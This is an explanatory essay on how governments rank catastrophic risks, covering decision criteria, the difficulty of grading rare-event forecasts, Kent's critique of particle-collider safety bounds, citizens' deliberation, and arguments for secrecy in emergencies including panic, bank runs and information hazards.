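# Public deliberation and open decision criteria in governing catastrophic risks

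## Decision criteria, public deliberation and what counts as a poor priority

Governments prepare for some disasters and leave others largely to chance. They stockpile vaccines, build flood walls, track asteroids and regulate new technologies, but money and attention are limited, so each effort leaves less for the others. Companies whose products could cause a disaster must similarly decide how much danger to accept. The organisations making these choices use rules for comparing risks, and they often keep those rules private. A separate question is whether outsiders should see the rules or help set them. The main practical issue is whether openness prevents poor prioritisation, meaning effort that goes to the wrong risks.

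### Catastrophic risks and the rules for ranking them

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill very large numbers of people, or do comparable damage, across a country or the world. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

There is no agreed threshold at which a disaster becomes a catastrophe. The definitions that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code in 2022 contain no number. They describe a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization", and an existential risk as one of extinction only. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021), an article on New Zealand's arrangements, refers to the loss of 10% or more of the human population, or of trillions of dollars. Others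 use 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, points out that cancer and cardiovascular disease would both qualify on a literal reading of that threshold, since cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. People who use the threshold evidently have sudden, novel events in mind. The wording affects budgets because harms that the definition excludes are never ranked.

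Decision criteria are the rules by which a body ranks risks or triggers action. Many governments keep a risk register, a list of risks with an assessment of how likely and how damaging each one is. British planners score a severe but plausible version of each risk, called the "reasonable worst-case scenario", and plot the risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Other criteria are less visible. The time horizon sets how far ahead planners look. Discounting counts a benefit for less the later it arrives, which determines how much weight future lives get. Boyd and Wilson complain that it hides the true value of prevention. Risk appetite is the amount of risk a body will accept before it acts to reduce it. An action threshold is a level of measured risk, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due.

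The way planners divide risks into categories is also a kind of decision criterion. New Zealand's pandemic plan, like many others, dealt with influenza, so it had no obvious place for coronaviruses, even though experts had been warning about them since SARS.

### An invented example

Take an imaginary country with three risks and enough money to address one of them. All the figures are made up.

| | Flood | Pandemic | New technology |
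|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 50 | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Cut in the risk that the money would buy | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths averted a year | 2.5 | 200 | 100 |

An official who ranks the risks by likelihood puts the flood first. One who multiplies likelihood by deaths puts the technology first, by a wide margin. But the money would halve the flood risk and barely reduce the technology risk, and a third official, who ranks by how many deaths the money would avert, puts the pandemic first. All three have the same facts but set different priorities because they use different criteria.

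Boyd and Wilson favour the last approach, or something close to it. They want governments to rank risks by the expected harm per year that action could avoid. This rule is sensible, but it needs more information than the others, and its ranking can easily change. If the chance of a technological disaster were 0.2% a year instead of 0.1%, the technology would tie with the pandemic at 200 deaths averted. At 0.3%, it would rank well ahead. If some of the technology risk were a risk of extinction, an official who counted people not yet born might put it first without changing any of the probabilities.

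Poor prioritisation means spending attention or money on some risks when the same effort on others would prevent more harm, by criteria that the decision-maker accepts or could publicly defend. A minister who funds the flood wall might still meet this standard by arguing that flood walls reliably work, or that the state owes special protection to people who live by the river. If her only reason is that floods are more frequent, she would struggle to meet it, since few people would defend saving 2.5 lives over 200 on that ground. Without the words "could publicly defend", a body could escape criticism by adopting whatever criterion fit its existing budget.

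The definition leaves room for disagreement about facts, such as whether the technology's annual risk is 0.1% or 0.2%, and about values, such as how much to care about future generations. A specialist may be able to spot a factual mistake but has no special standing on questions of value.

### Why rare events make priorities hard to grade

Suppose the country funds the pandemic programme, which is the right choice if the criterion is deaths averted. In somewhat more than half of all decades, it would have at least one flood and no pandemic. Voters would then remember that the government had neglected floods and funded a programme against a pandemic that didn't happen.

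We also learn very little from years without an accident. The ranking depends on whether the technology risk is closer to 0.1% or 0.2% a year. The chance of fifty years without an accident is 95% at the lower figure and 90% at the higher one, so such a record would hardly shift a reasonable person's view.

A 20% forecast of rain isn't wrong just because it rained. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, explains that such probabilities can only be judged over many cases, and that even a full year of data gave limited evidence about the heavier downpours. Counting correct forecasts is not enough, because if a technology had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, someone who always predicted no disaster would be right about 999 years in 1,000, but their forecasts would be useless. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) makes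 the general point that as an event becomes rarer, an accuracy score comes to measure only how well the forecaster predicts non-events. According to *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), forecasting tournaments could not yet assess accuracy on low-probability questions about long-run risks, and good calibration on ordinary questions (events given a 20% chance happening about 20% of the time) does not carry over well to rare ones.

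Waiting for a disaster and seeing who predicted it is a worse way to judge forecasters, because it favors those who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares two forecasters on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One made the best possible use of the available information. The other, the "extremist", added a large constant to each of the first forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the extremist did better.

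The same paper discusses the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Public inquiries are open to the same bias, because they start from cases in which the disaster happened.

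Some analysts, including Willis and colleagues, respond by giving probabilities a smaller role. Willis and colleagues consider the evidence thin, with published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to above 80%. They also consider it uneven, since the geological record and telescopes support an estimate of one impact in roughly 10 million years for the largest asteroids, but nothing comparable exists for artificial intelligence. They argue that putting such numbers side by side "would submerge more information than it would reveal". In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) finds the same weakness in cost-benefit analysis, which works well when analysts can quantify the odds with reasonable confidence and much less well when they can't. But he warns that leaving catastrophes out could seriously skew the result.

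That warning seems right, but a finance ministry still has to divide the money, and any division implies some view about which dangers are more likely or easier to reduce. If outcomes can't show within a working lifetime whether that view was correct, reviewers have to judge the reasoning behind it. They need to see that reasoning to check whether the list omits a serious risk, whether the evidence supports the figures and whether the ranking follows from the stated rule.

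### What a body can publish, and when

Disclosure can mean publishing at least five different things. The imaginary government could publish its criteria, such as "we rank by deaths averted over ten years". It could publish its evidence, such as the studies behind the 2% figure for a pandemic. It could publish its reasons for choosing the pandemic programme this year. It could publish the minutes, which record who argued for what. It could also publish the results, including what the money bought and whether the programme worked when tested.

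Public deliberation and open decision criteria do not always go together in practice, and health services, which have to refuse some treatments to afford others, have argued about both for decades. *Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health*, a study of South African court judgments, separates transparency in rationale, where a body publishes the facts and reasons that directly support a decision, from transparency in process, where it also publishes all the meetings, deliberation and research. Under one influential framework, accountability for reasonableness, a health service should give relevant reasons in public and allow appeals, but it need not set all its criteria in advance. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* discusses that gap in the case of NICE, the body that advises on which treatments Britain's health service should fund, and argues that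 since NICE has standardised its reasons, people can fairly expect a general account of them.

Explaining decisions one at a time is a serious weakness in governing catastrophic risks, because each reason may sound fine while the rule changes between decisions. A government might cite likelihood for floods and severity for pandemics. Readers can check for consistency only if the criteria are published. They also need the evidence, because otherwise they know the formula but can't check what went into it. The evidence is the part most likely to contain an information hazard, which is true information whose spread can cause harm or help someone cause it. A government can still explain how it scores biological attacks without describing one.

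The timing of publication also matters. David Heald's *Varieties of Transparency* distinguishes transparency in real time from transparency in retrospect. Publishing before a decision gives critics a chance to change it, and makes it harder to pick a criterion that suits a conclusion already reached. Open meetings or running updates during a decision expose the argument while it is unfinished. Publishing afterwards leaves the discussion undisturbed, but the body may already have spent the money. The best time may differ for each item, since criteria can be published years before there are any results.

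### Deliberation, consultation, polling and scrutiny

Public deliberation is separate from publishing information, since a government can publish everything without asking for anyone's opinion. In public deliberation, members of the public hear evidence, exchange reasons and reach considered judgements. This usually takes place in a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by stratified lottery, such as a citizens' assembly, a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll.

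According to the OECD, the lottery normally has two stages. The authority invites a very large number of randomly selected people, then draws the members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the group broadly matches the population. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which covers nearly 300 such exercises, recommends at least four full days of meetings in person, access to a wide range of evidence, and a public commitment by the authority to respond. Governments handle most catastrophic risks at the national and international levels, but only 15% of the exercises were national and 3% international.

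Consultation differs from deliberation in who takes part. Ole Norheim, writing for UN DESA, the United Nations' economic and social department, distinguishes deliberative bodies from hearings, which gather the views of experts and interested parties on a draft, and from town halls and petitions, where participants select themselves. These channels cost little to run and may bring in knowledge that the government lacks, but the people who use them are seldom typical of the public. An opinion poll can reach a representative sample, but it collects what the OECD calls "opinion giving", answers from people who have not first had to learn about the issue or listen to others.

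Parliamentary scrutiny lets elected members ask the questions, hold inquiries and embarrass a minister. Boyd and Wilson think a select committee would last because it is part of parliament's structure, but they call it inherently political and worry about election cycles. They prefer an independent commissioner who reports to parliament, though they admit that a government could ignore the advice.

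In the imaginary country, a citizens' jury might be a good way to decide whether deaths averted is the right measure, or how much present taxpayers owe to people a century from now, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the technology risk is 0.1% or 0.2%. The OECD considers deliberation well suited to value dilemmas, trade-offs and long-term issues. Boyd and Wilson suggest citizen juries and surveys for a similar purpose because, they argue, the public's risk appetite is the one that counts.

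### From publication to a better priority

Openness can improve what governments do. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (Kosack and Fung, 2014) describes a trial in Uganda in which researchers gave communities score cards on their local health services, with comparisons to other places. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in the communities without cards. The paper reviews 16 experiments of this general type and finds mixed results; Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the review counts eleven as successes. Publishing a government's risk priorities leads to improvement less directly, because nobody can see whether it has overrated the risk of a flood relative to a pandemic in the way a villager can see whether the nurse turned up.

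For openness to prevent a poor priority, five links have to hold:

1. The body publishes something informative.
2. Someone competent reads it.
3. The reader notices the error.
4. Critics can press the point.
5. The body changes course.

Researchers on transparency have described similar chains of four to ten steps. A failure at any step stops the process. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of succeeding, the whole chain would succeed only about a third of the time.

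It can be hard to publish risk information that readers can use. *Governance by Transparency* recounts that when American policymakers wanted car buyers to know which vehicles tended to roll over, they turned the probabilities into five-star ratings, because bare facts were easily lost amid the advertising. A risk register that lists the flood, the pandemic and the technology in alphabetical order, without showing what money could do about each, might satisfy a disclosure law but give readers no way to spot a poor priority. Spotting one takes knowledge and some independence. Pressing the point takes a newspaper, a court, a parliamentary committee or an electorate that cares. Changing course may require an official to admit that last year's budget was wrong.

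Each kind of evidence tests different links. Studies of committees that work in public help show what members are willing to say, and therefore whether the published record is informative. Surveys and elections help show whether critics will find an audience and whether voters reward a government that listens. Trials of deliberation test whether ordinary people, given time and evidence, can weigh a criterion and find its flaws. Published risk registers let researchers check whether outsiders found errors and whether later editions changed. Published action thresholds test the final link most directly, because the body has said in advance what it will do. Inquiries after disasters can trace a failure through all five links, but they cover only failures that ended in disaster.

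## The case for publishing criteria and involving the public

Writers on catastrophic risk make six main arguments for openness. Some of these arguments support publishing a government's criteria and evidence, while others support giving the public a say in the decision.

### Error correction

The simplest argument is that publication lets outsiders find mistakes.

Premise 1: Assessments of extreme risks are likely to contain mistakes, because the events are so rare that experience seldom exposes an error.

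Premise 2: Outsiders can find some of the mistakes that the assessors miss.

Premise 3: Outsiders can't check what they can't see.

Conclusion: Governments should publish their assessments.

Boyd and Wilson argue that assessments of extreme risk should be open to peer review. They mention a 2021 legal action over an alleged miscalculation by New Zealand's Climate Change Commission. That case would have been hard to bring if the Commission had kept its calculations secret.

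The Odyssean Institute, which has designed a planning process that combines expert forecasting, modelling and citizens' deliberation, makes the bolder claim that a lack of transparency, along with party politics, let very poor priorities stay hidden in Britain before Covid-19. That may be partly true, but Britain was already publishing a risk register, and the danger from coronaviruses was publicly known. Boyd and Wilson call Covid-19 a "black elephant", meaning a catastrophe that experts widely predict and governments ignore. To establish its claim, the Institute would have to identify an error in a secret document and show that outsiders would probably have caught it.

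A government could also have its work checked without publishing it, by hiring a "red team", a group of independent experts who look for weaknesses in a plan, and swearing them to secrecy. Boyd and Wilson themselves recommend red teams. But the government chooses the team, and it may choose people who share its assumptions. If the team finds something embarrassing, nobody else will know. A dispute among physicists about a particle collider is a good example of what an uninvited critic can add.

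### Kent's calculation

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider. Newspapers reported fears that this could destroy the world. In one scenario, the collisions would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary nuclei in a runaway reaction and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups, Wit Busza's and Arnon Dar's, also offered evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars do not seem to be turning into strange matter. The groups used these observations to calculate upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during the collider's planned ten years of operation.

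Dar's group described its main bound, 2 in 100 million, as "safe and stringent". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked what that meant in lives. He multiplied the chance of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, which was then about 6 billion:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The same sum for the other bounds gives a wide range.

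| Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at that bound |
|---|---|
| Busza's group, least cautious assumptions: 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar's group, main bound: 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza's group, intermediate assumptions: 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza's group, most cautious assumptions: 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, not estimates of how many people the collider would kill. They only rule out risks above a certain level, and Kent stresses that the true risk could be zero, as it would be if current theory is right. To judge whether the astronomical evidence was reassuring enough on its own, he says, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly at the bound. He thinks the US government would clearly never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. On the usual assumption that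 people are averse to risk, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability of disaster by the world's population. But Dar's group and Busza's group had both made elementary mistakes about what their probabilities implied. Dar's group wrote that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The bound allowed a chance of up to 2 in 100 million that a ten-year run would destroy the Earth, so over 50 million such runs it was consistent with a high chance of disaster. In the first version of its paper, Busza's group gave a weakest bound of about 1 in 10,000 and said that this left "a comfortable margin of error".

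After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said that it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. It stressed that the theoretical arguments were compelling by themselves, and Kent accepts that this position may be defensible. Publication had allowed a critic to find a mistake and get it corrected. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly on the strength of the original paper, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

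### Why set the threshold first

Neither group had said beforehand how small the risk needed to be. Kent complains that when scientists call a risk low without comparing it to an existing threshold, the public may reasonably see the exercise as public relations. He discusses several possible standards, which differ enormously.

| Standard | Highest acceptable chance per year |
|---|---|
| Smaller than the risk of extinction from a large asteroid | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |
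| Consistent with British rules on nuclear waste, counting only people alive now | Well below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The same, but counting future generations | Well below 10⁻²² |

Kent derives the figure of 10⁻¹⁵ from a British rule that limited certain radiation risks to one in a million a year, for events that would typically kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed 6 billion would be about a billion times worse, so he divides the limit by a billion. To count future generations, he supposes that 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and that each lives for 100 years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times the number alive at any one time, so he makes the limit another 10 million times stricter.

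The main bound from Dar's group is 2 in a billion a year. This is close to the asteroid standard but about 2 million times too high for the nuclear waste standard. Anyone who saw the bound first could pick a standard that made the collider look nearly acceptable or extremely reckless. That is a strong reason to choose the standard before seeing the bound, and to publish it.

The case for publishing criteria doesn't tell us which standard to choose. Some people objected that Kent had counted the experiment's costs but not its benefits, and that such strict limits would stop a great deal of science. He concedes that benefits might justify a risk, but says they can't make it negligible, and officials had reassured the public that it was negligible. He also replies that further research could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a lot. It could hardly have lowered them to 10⁻²²,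 though, because the chance of a mistake in the safety study would be far greater than that, so a limit that strict would amount to a ban.

### Commitment

Boyd and Wilson's other argument for publication is that it puts a government under pressure to act. They call transparency "a commitment device".

Premise 1: A government that has published a risk can't claim that it didn't know.

Premise 2: It must then either reduce the risk or openly accept it.

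Premise 3: Ministers will be reluctant to accept a serious risk openly unless they think the public would accept it too.

Conclusion: Publishing a risk makes neglect less likely.

The word "must" is too strong, because a government may have no legal duty to do either. It can publish a risk and then say nothing more about it. This is easiest when the register names nobody responsible and sets no deadline for a response. It is also easier when the disaster is unlikely to happen before the next election, or when most of the people who would suffer have not been born.

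Boyd and Wilson give several examples of official advice that had no effect in New Zealand. Governments there have sometimes disregarded the parliamentary commissioner for the environment. A National Party government left the Public Health Advisory Committee powerless. A series of reports called "Understanding Risk" ended after the chief science adviser's term finished and the government changed. Boyd and Wilson propose legal protections, including guaranteed funding, reports on fixed dates and a named leader responsible for the work. New Zealand has partly done this. Since 2020 the law has required the head of each government department to publish a briefing on long-term risks every three years, independently of ministers, but this duty does not include acting on the briefing.

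If publication did bind governments, ministers could have a reason to keep awkward risks off the list, or to avoid studying them. Boyd and Wilson report that worries about information requests and appearances may already discourage officials from working on risk. Giving an independent body control of the list would reduce this problem. But commitment helps only if the ranking is sound, because a government that has publicly overrated floods will be under pressure to build too many flood walls.

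### Values

How much to spend on protecting people who will live in 500 years is a question of value. Boyd and Wilson (2018), in *Existential Risks*, observe that several answers are defensible. A government could count future people equally, count them for less or count only people alive today. Since evidence can't settle the matter, and the public will pay for the policy and live with its results, they conclude that New Zealand should find out what its people think after informed discussion.

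They also calculate how much is at stake. They assume a population of six million from 2040, look 1,000 years ahead and discount each later year by 1%. This gives 70 million years of life for New Zealanders already alive and 515 million for those not yet born. They value each year at NZ$45,000, which is roughly national income per person, and suppose that there is a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the next year:

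585 million × NZ$45,000 × 0.001 = about NZ$26 billion

On these assumptions, it would be rational for New Zealand to spend up to NZ$26 billion to eliminate that risk. Boyd and Wilson also give the years of life at a 3% discount rate, and for living people alone. Repeating the calculation with those figures shows how much the result depends on value judgements.

| Who counts | 1% discount rate | 3% discount rate |
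|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 1,000 years | NZ$26 billion | NZ$8.4 billion |
| Only people alive now | NZ$3.2 billion | NZ$2.4 billion |

The largest figure is about 11 times the smallest, although the chance of catastrophe is the same in all four. Every figure in the table would justify spending NZ$1 billion on a programme that eliminated the risk, so at that cost the disagreement about future people wouldn't matter. If the programme cost NZ$10 billion, the decision would depend entirely on values, and a public discussion of them would be worthwhile.

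However, the probability matters just as much. At 0.01%, the top figure would fall to NZ$2.6 billion, and nobody knows the probability to within a factor of ten.

A deeper objection is that future people can't take part, and the interests of today's voters may conflict with theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Boyd and Wilson quote, thinks it plausible that most people would favour reducing existential risk after proper deliberation, even if nobody represented future people. Boyd and Wilson reply that this needs to be tested. The objection also applies to ministers and specialists, since they too belong to the present generation.

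### Legitimacy

Some philosophers argue that governments owe openness to the people they govern, whether or not it improves decisions. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle is incompatible with being made public. John Rawls similarly held that the principles of a just society must be ones that all its members could know and still accept.

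Kant's test applies to the principle behind a policy, not to every detail. A government could keep the locations of its vaccine stores secret and still pass, as long as it announced that it was doing so and explained why. It would find it harder to announce that it leaves certain risks out of its plans because they are embarrassing.

Norman Daniels and James Sabin turned a similar idea into accountability for reasonableness, the framework for health services mentioned earlier. It has four conditions:

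1. Publicity: the service makes its decisions and reasons public.
2. Relevance: it relies on reasons that bear on the decision, such as a treatment's poor value for money.
3. Revision: people can complain, and the service can change its mind.
4. Enforcement: an institution makes sure that the service meets the other conditions.

The argument for these conditions is that reasonable people will disagree about which patients should get scarce treatment but may still agree on a fair way to decide. A person who loses under a fair procedure has some reason to accept the result. Ole Norheim writes in the article for UN DESA that Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom have adopted the framework in full or in part. Norheim extends the reasoning to pandemics, where policies work better if people comply. Denmark, Sweden and Norway relied mainly on experts at first, but after a few months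 they began to publish more of their evidence and their reasons for changing policy. An international panel that reviewed the pandemic response found that this had helped trust.

The third condition is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. A patient who can't get a drug knows it and can appeal. When a government underfunds pandemic preparation, no particular person has lost anything yet, so nobody has an obvious reason to complain. A government could create an independent commissioner with the right to appeal on the public's behalf.

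A fair process can also produce a bad decision. A government could give relevant reasons, hear every complaint and still fund the wrong programme. Legitimacy is a good reason for openness, but it does not by itself ensure better priorities.

### Better judgement from diverse groups

The political theorist Hélène Landemore offers a more ambitious argument, which is that including everyone produces better decisions. In outline:

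Premise 1: Nobody can predict which problems a society will face, so nobody can pick the right experts in advance.

Premise 2: Including everyone on equal terms brings in the widest range of ways of thinking.

Premise 3: For solving problems, a group's variety of thinking matters more than the ability of its individual members.

Conclusion: Inclusive discussion followed by a majority vote is likely to produce better decisions than rule by a few.

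The case for majority voting is partly based on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose that 101 people vote on whether a danger is serious, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they vote sincerely and independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, this rises to 99.9%. But adding people makes the majority less accurate if each person is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 1,001 people will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

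In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons argue that voters are probably wrong about many important questions, including some about existential risk. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most people have little reason to study the issues. Politicians gain from policies that bring visible benefits soon. Porter and Gibbons add that the right answer is often not on the ballot. They doubt that democracy always does best at reducing existential risk, but they don't claim to know of a better system.

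Their criticism applies less to a citizens' jury, whose members have several days to study a question and know that their votes count. But jurors' judgments are less independent of one another. If all the jurors hear the same misleading briefing, they may all make the same mistake, in which case adding more jurors doesn't help.

Premise 3 comes from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example, restated here with pandemic plans. Suppose there are four possible plans, from Plan 1 (the worst) to Plan 4 (the best). Ann can only improve Plan 1 to Plan 2 and Plan 3 to Plan 4. Ben can only improve Plan 2 to Plan 3. When they work alone, Ann does better on average across the four starting plans. But if they start with Plan 1, Ann stops at Plan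 2, as would a committee of ten people with her skills, while Ann and Ben together reach Plan 4.

This is a useful point about teams, but Romaniega argues that Hong and Page come close to assuming it in their theorem. They assume that someone can always improve any plan except the best one, that nobody ever makes a plan worse, and that copies of the best person add nothing. The mathematics then compares a group that has all the necessary skills with what amounts to one person, although Hong and Page described it as comparing 20 people chosen at random with the 20 ablest. Romaniega changes some of the assumptions and proves the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, but denies that we can learn anything about society from either theorem.

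Hong and Page's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on which plans are better, an assumption that matters especially for catastrophic risks. The argument from values starts from the fact that people disagree, for instance about how much future generations count. Advocates of public deliberation therefore can't use the theorem on the questions where the case for asking the public is strongest.

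Landemore says that her argument is deductive and can serve as a benchmark even if real democracies fall short of it. Part of the argument still holds, since a planning committee of only influenza specialists would probably gain from adding a coronavirus specialist, a logistics manager and a nurse. This is a reason to look for people with the missing knowledge, and choosing members by lottery might or might not find them.

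### Bias among specialists

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise the researchers who study existential risk. They argue that the field's founders and most influential writers hold unusual values, that those values affect which risks the field takes seriously, and that the consequences fall on everyone. They conclude that researchers should state their assumptions openly and submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

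Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines a hope that technology will transform human nature, a wish to maximise total wellbeing, and the view that effects on the distant future matter most. Under Bostrom's definition, a world in which people lived well for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction. Most people would probably find that strange. Newer definitions refer more vaguely to the loss of humanity's "potential". Cremer and Kemp consider this worse in one respect, because readers can no longer see what the writer values.

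Some of their evidence is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of respondents were men. Neither survey was of existential risk researchers. They also acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their claim that democratic groups judge more accurately relies on Landemore and on Hong and Page, so the problems with the theorem apply to it too.

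The example about technological progress is more persuasive, because in that case the definition determines what counts as a risk. Kent similarly worried that the collider physicists' idea of an acceptable risk might not match the opinion of the public or professional risk analysts. However, another physicist caught the physicists' mistakes, and an assembly of citizens might well have missed them.

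Cremer and Kemp first released their paper in December 2021, and it caused an argument among researchers and funders. Cremer (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about the paper's reception, that some people had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending donors. Several funders replied publicly that they welcomed criticism, and one said that it would not count against the authors. Such fear, if widespread, would be a problem even if unfounded, because colleagues who are afraid to speak can't correct each other's errors.

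Other readers attacked the argument itself. One complained that the paper covered too much, often asserted its case without arguing for it, and did not address the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Putting priorities to a vote could also miss many risks that are neglected because few people have heard of them, since a representative group would be unlikely to propose them. Cremer and Kemp can answer that they want citizens to judge specialists' recommendations, and that specialists would still search for the risks.

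Part of the field has accepted some of the criticism. In May 2023, researchers who had attended a workshop run by two of its leading centres wrote in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field needed a diversity of methods and perspectives and had not yet achieved it. Recruiting different specialists is slow and convening citizens is expensive, but stating the value judgements behind a ranking takes almost no time or money. It would let readers see whether a risk came first because of the evidence or because of its author's hopes for the future.

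## The case for secrecy and delegation in emergencies

Publishing a risk ranking and inviting criticism takes time and lets anyone read the result, including people who mean harm. Both problems matter more in an emergency. Defenders of secrecy add that publicity changes how advisers talk, and defenders of delegation (leaving decisions to officials or specialists) add that the public often worries about the wrong dangers. Secrecy and delegation can exist separately, since a president can decide alone and publish everything, and a large committee can meet in private.

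### Speed

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make the best-known argument for delegation in a crisis. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, they argue that courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive during an emergency. They reason that the executive has the intelligence reports and can act quickly and secretly, while judges know little about the threat and apply rules that suit calmer times. Listing the errors of past presidents doesn't refute this argument, because Posner and Vermeule accept that the executive will make mistakes. They think that judges who tried to correct those mistakes would usually make things worse.

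In a pandemic, the harm from delay is easy to calculate. If infections double every three days, they grow 25-fold during a two-week debate.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people can act fast in an emergency without giving up deliberation, because they can deliberate beforehand. A bystander who gives a stranger cardiopulmonary resuscitation has a few minutes at most, but she can act at once because doctors worked out the procedure years earlier and she has practised it. Scarry's other examples include agreements between communities in Saskatchewan to help one another in a disaster, and Switzerland's nuclear shelters. She worries most about nuclear weapons, which a US president can launch without asking Congress, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

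Her answer works well for emergencies that somebody foresaw, but less well for others. Before Covid-19, according to Boyd and Wilson, New Zealand's decision makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine, which turned out to be their most effective measures. A government that could only follow its existing plan would have done worse. But a country can settle in advance who may close the border, how soon they must explain why and when the power expires, even if it does not know which disease it will face.

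Speed is a weaker argument for secrecy, because a government can usually announce a decision as it makes it. In *The Credible Executive* (2007), Posner and Vermeule themselves suggest that a well-meaning president may want to reveal more than the law requires, since the public otherwise can't tell good intentions from bad ones. Speed also doesn't matter for most of the choices that set priorities, such as how many masks to stockpile over the next ten years.

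### Panic

Officials sometimes withhold bad news because they expect people to panic. If they are right, a warning could do more damage than the hazard, especially if the hazard never arrives.

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that people seldom panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who began publishing on panic in 1954 and later co-founded the Disaster Research Center in Ohio, concluded that headlong flight is rare and tends to happen when people think they are about to be trapped and feel both powerless and alone. Survivors more often help each other, and officials often have trouble persuading people to leave.

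Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that people in charge may wrongly fear that the public will panic, cause the public to panic, or panic themselves. Writers on disasters now call this "elite panic", and many cite New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 as an example. Two days after the storm, the mayor ordered police to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Many of the reports of violence that had alarmed officials turned out to be false or exaggerated.

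Most of this research concerns fires, storms and similar disasters, in which people can see the danger and do something about it. It is weaker evidence of how people would react to an official estimate that nuclear war was likely this year.

Bank runs are an exception. Suppose 100 people have each deposited £1,000 in a bank, which has put the money into long-term loans that it could sell today for only £70,000. If everyone tried to withdraw, the first 70 people would get everything back and the last 30 would get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore hurry, even if she knows that the bank would be fine if everyone stayed calm. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the mathematics in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion, and the next day its customers withdrew $42 billion.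 Hoarding works similarly, because a shopper who expects others to empty the shelves has good reason to get there first.

Secrecy can help in an emergency. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent two failing banks, RBS and HBOS, as much as £61.6 billion, and did not tell the public until November 2009. An announcement at the time could have started the run the loans were meant to prevent. But shareholders of another bank, Lloyds, voted to take over HBOS while the loans were still secret.

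Deposit insurance is often a better remedy for bank runs than secrecy, because people with insured savings have little reason to run. Most risk assessments give people no reason to rush to act before others do. An official who wants to withhold a volcano forecast for fear of panic should be able to say what people would rush to get.

### Dangerous knowledge

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues ways that true information can do harm. The harm can come from details, such as a set of instructions, or from a general idea that is enough to set a capable person to work. Drawing attention to facts can also be harmful, even when they are all public already, because an official document that picks out the most promising few saves an attacker the trouble of searching. A risk register that ranked possible attacks by damage per dollar would be hazardous for this reason, even if it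 contained no secrets.

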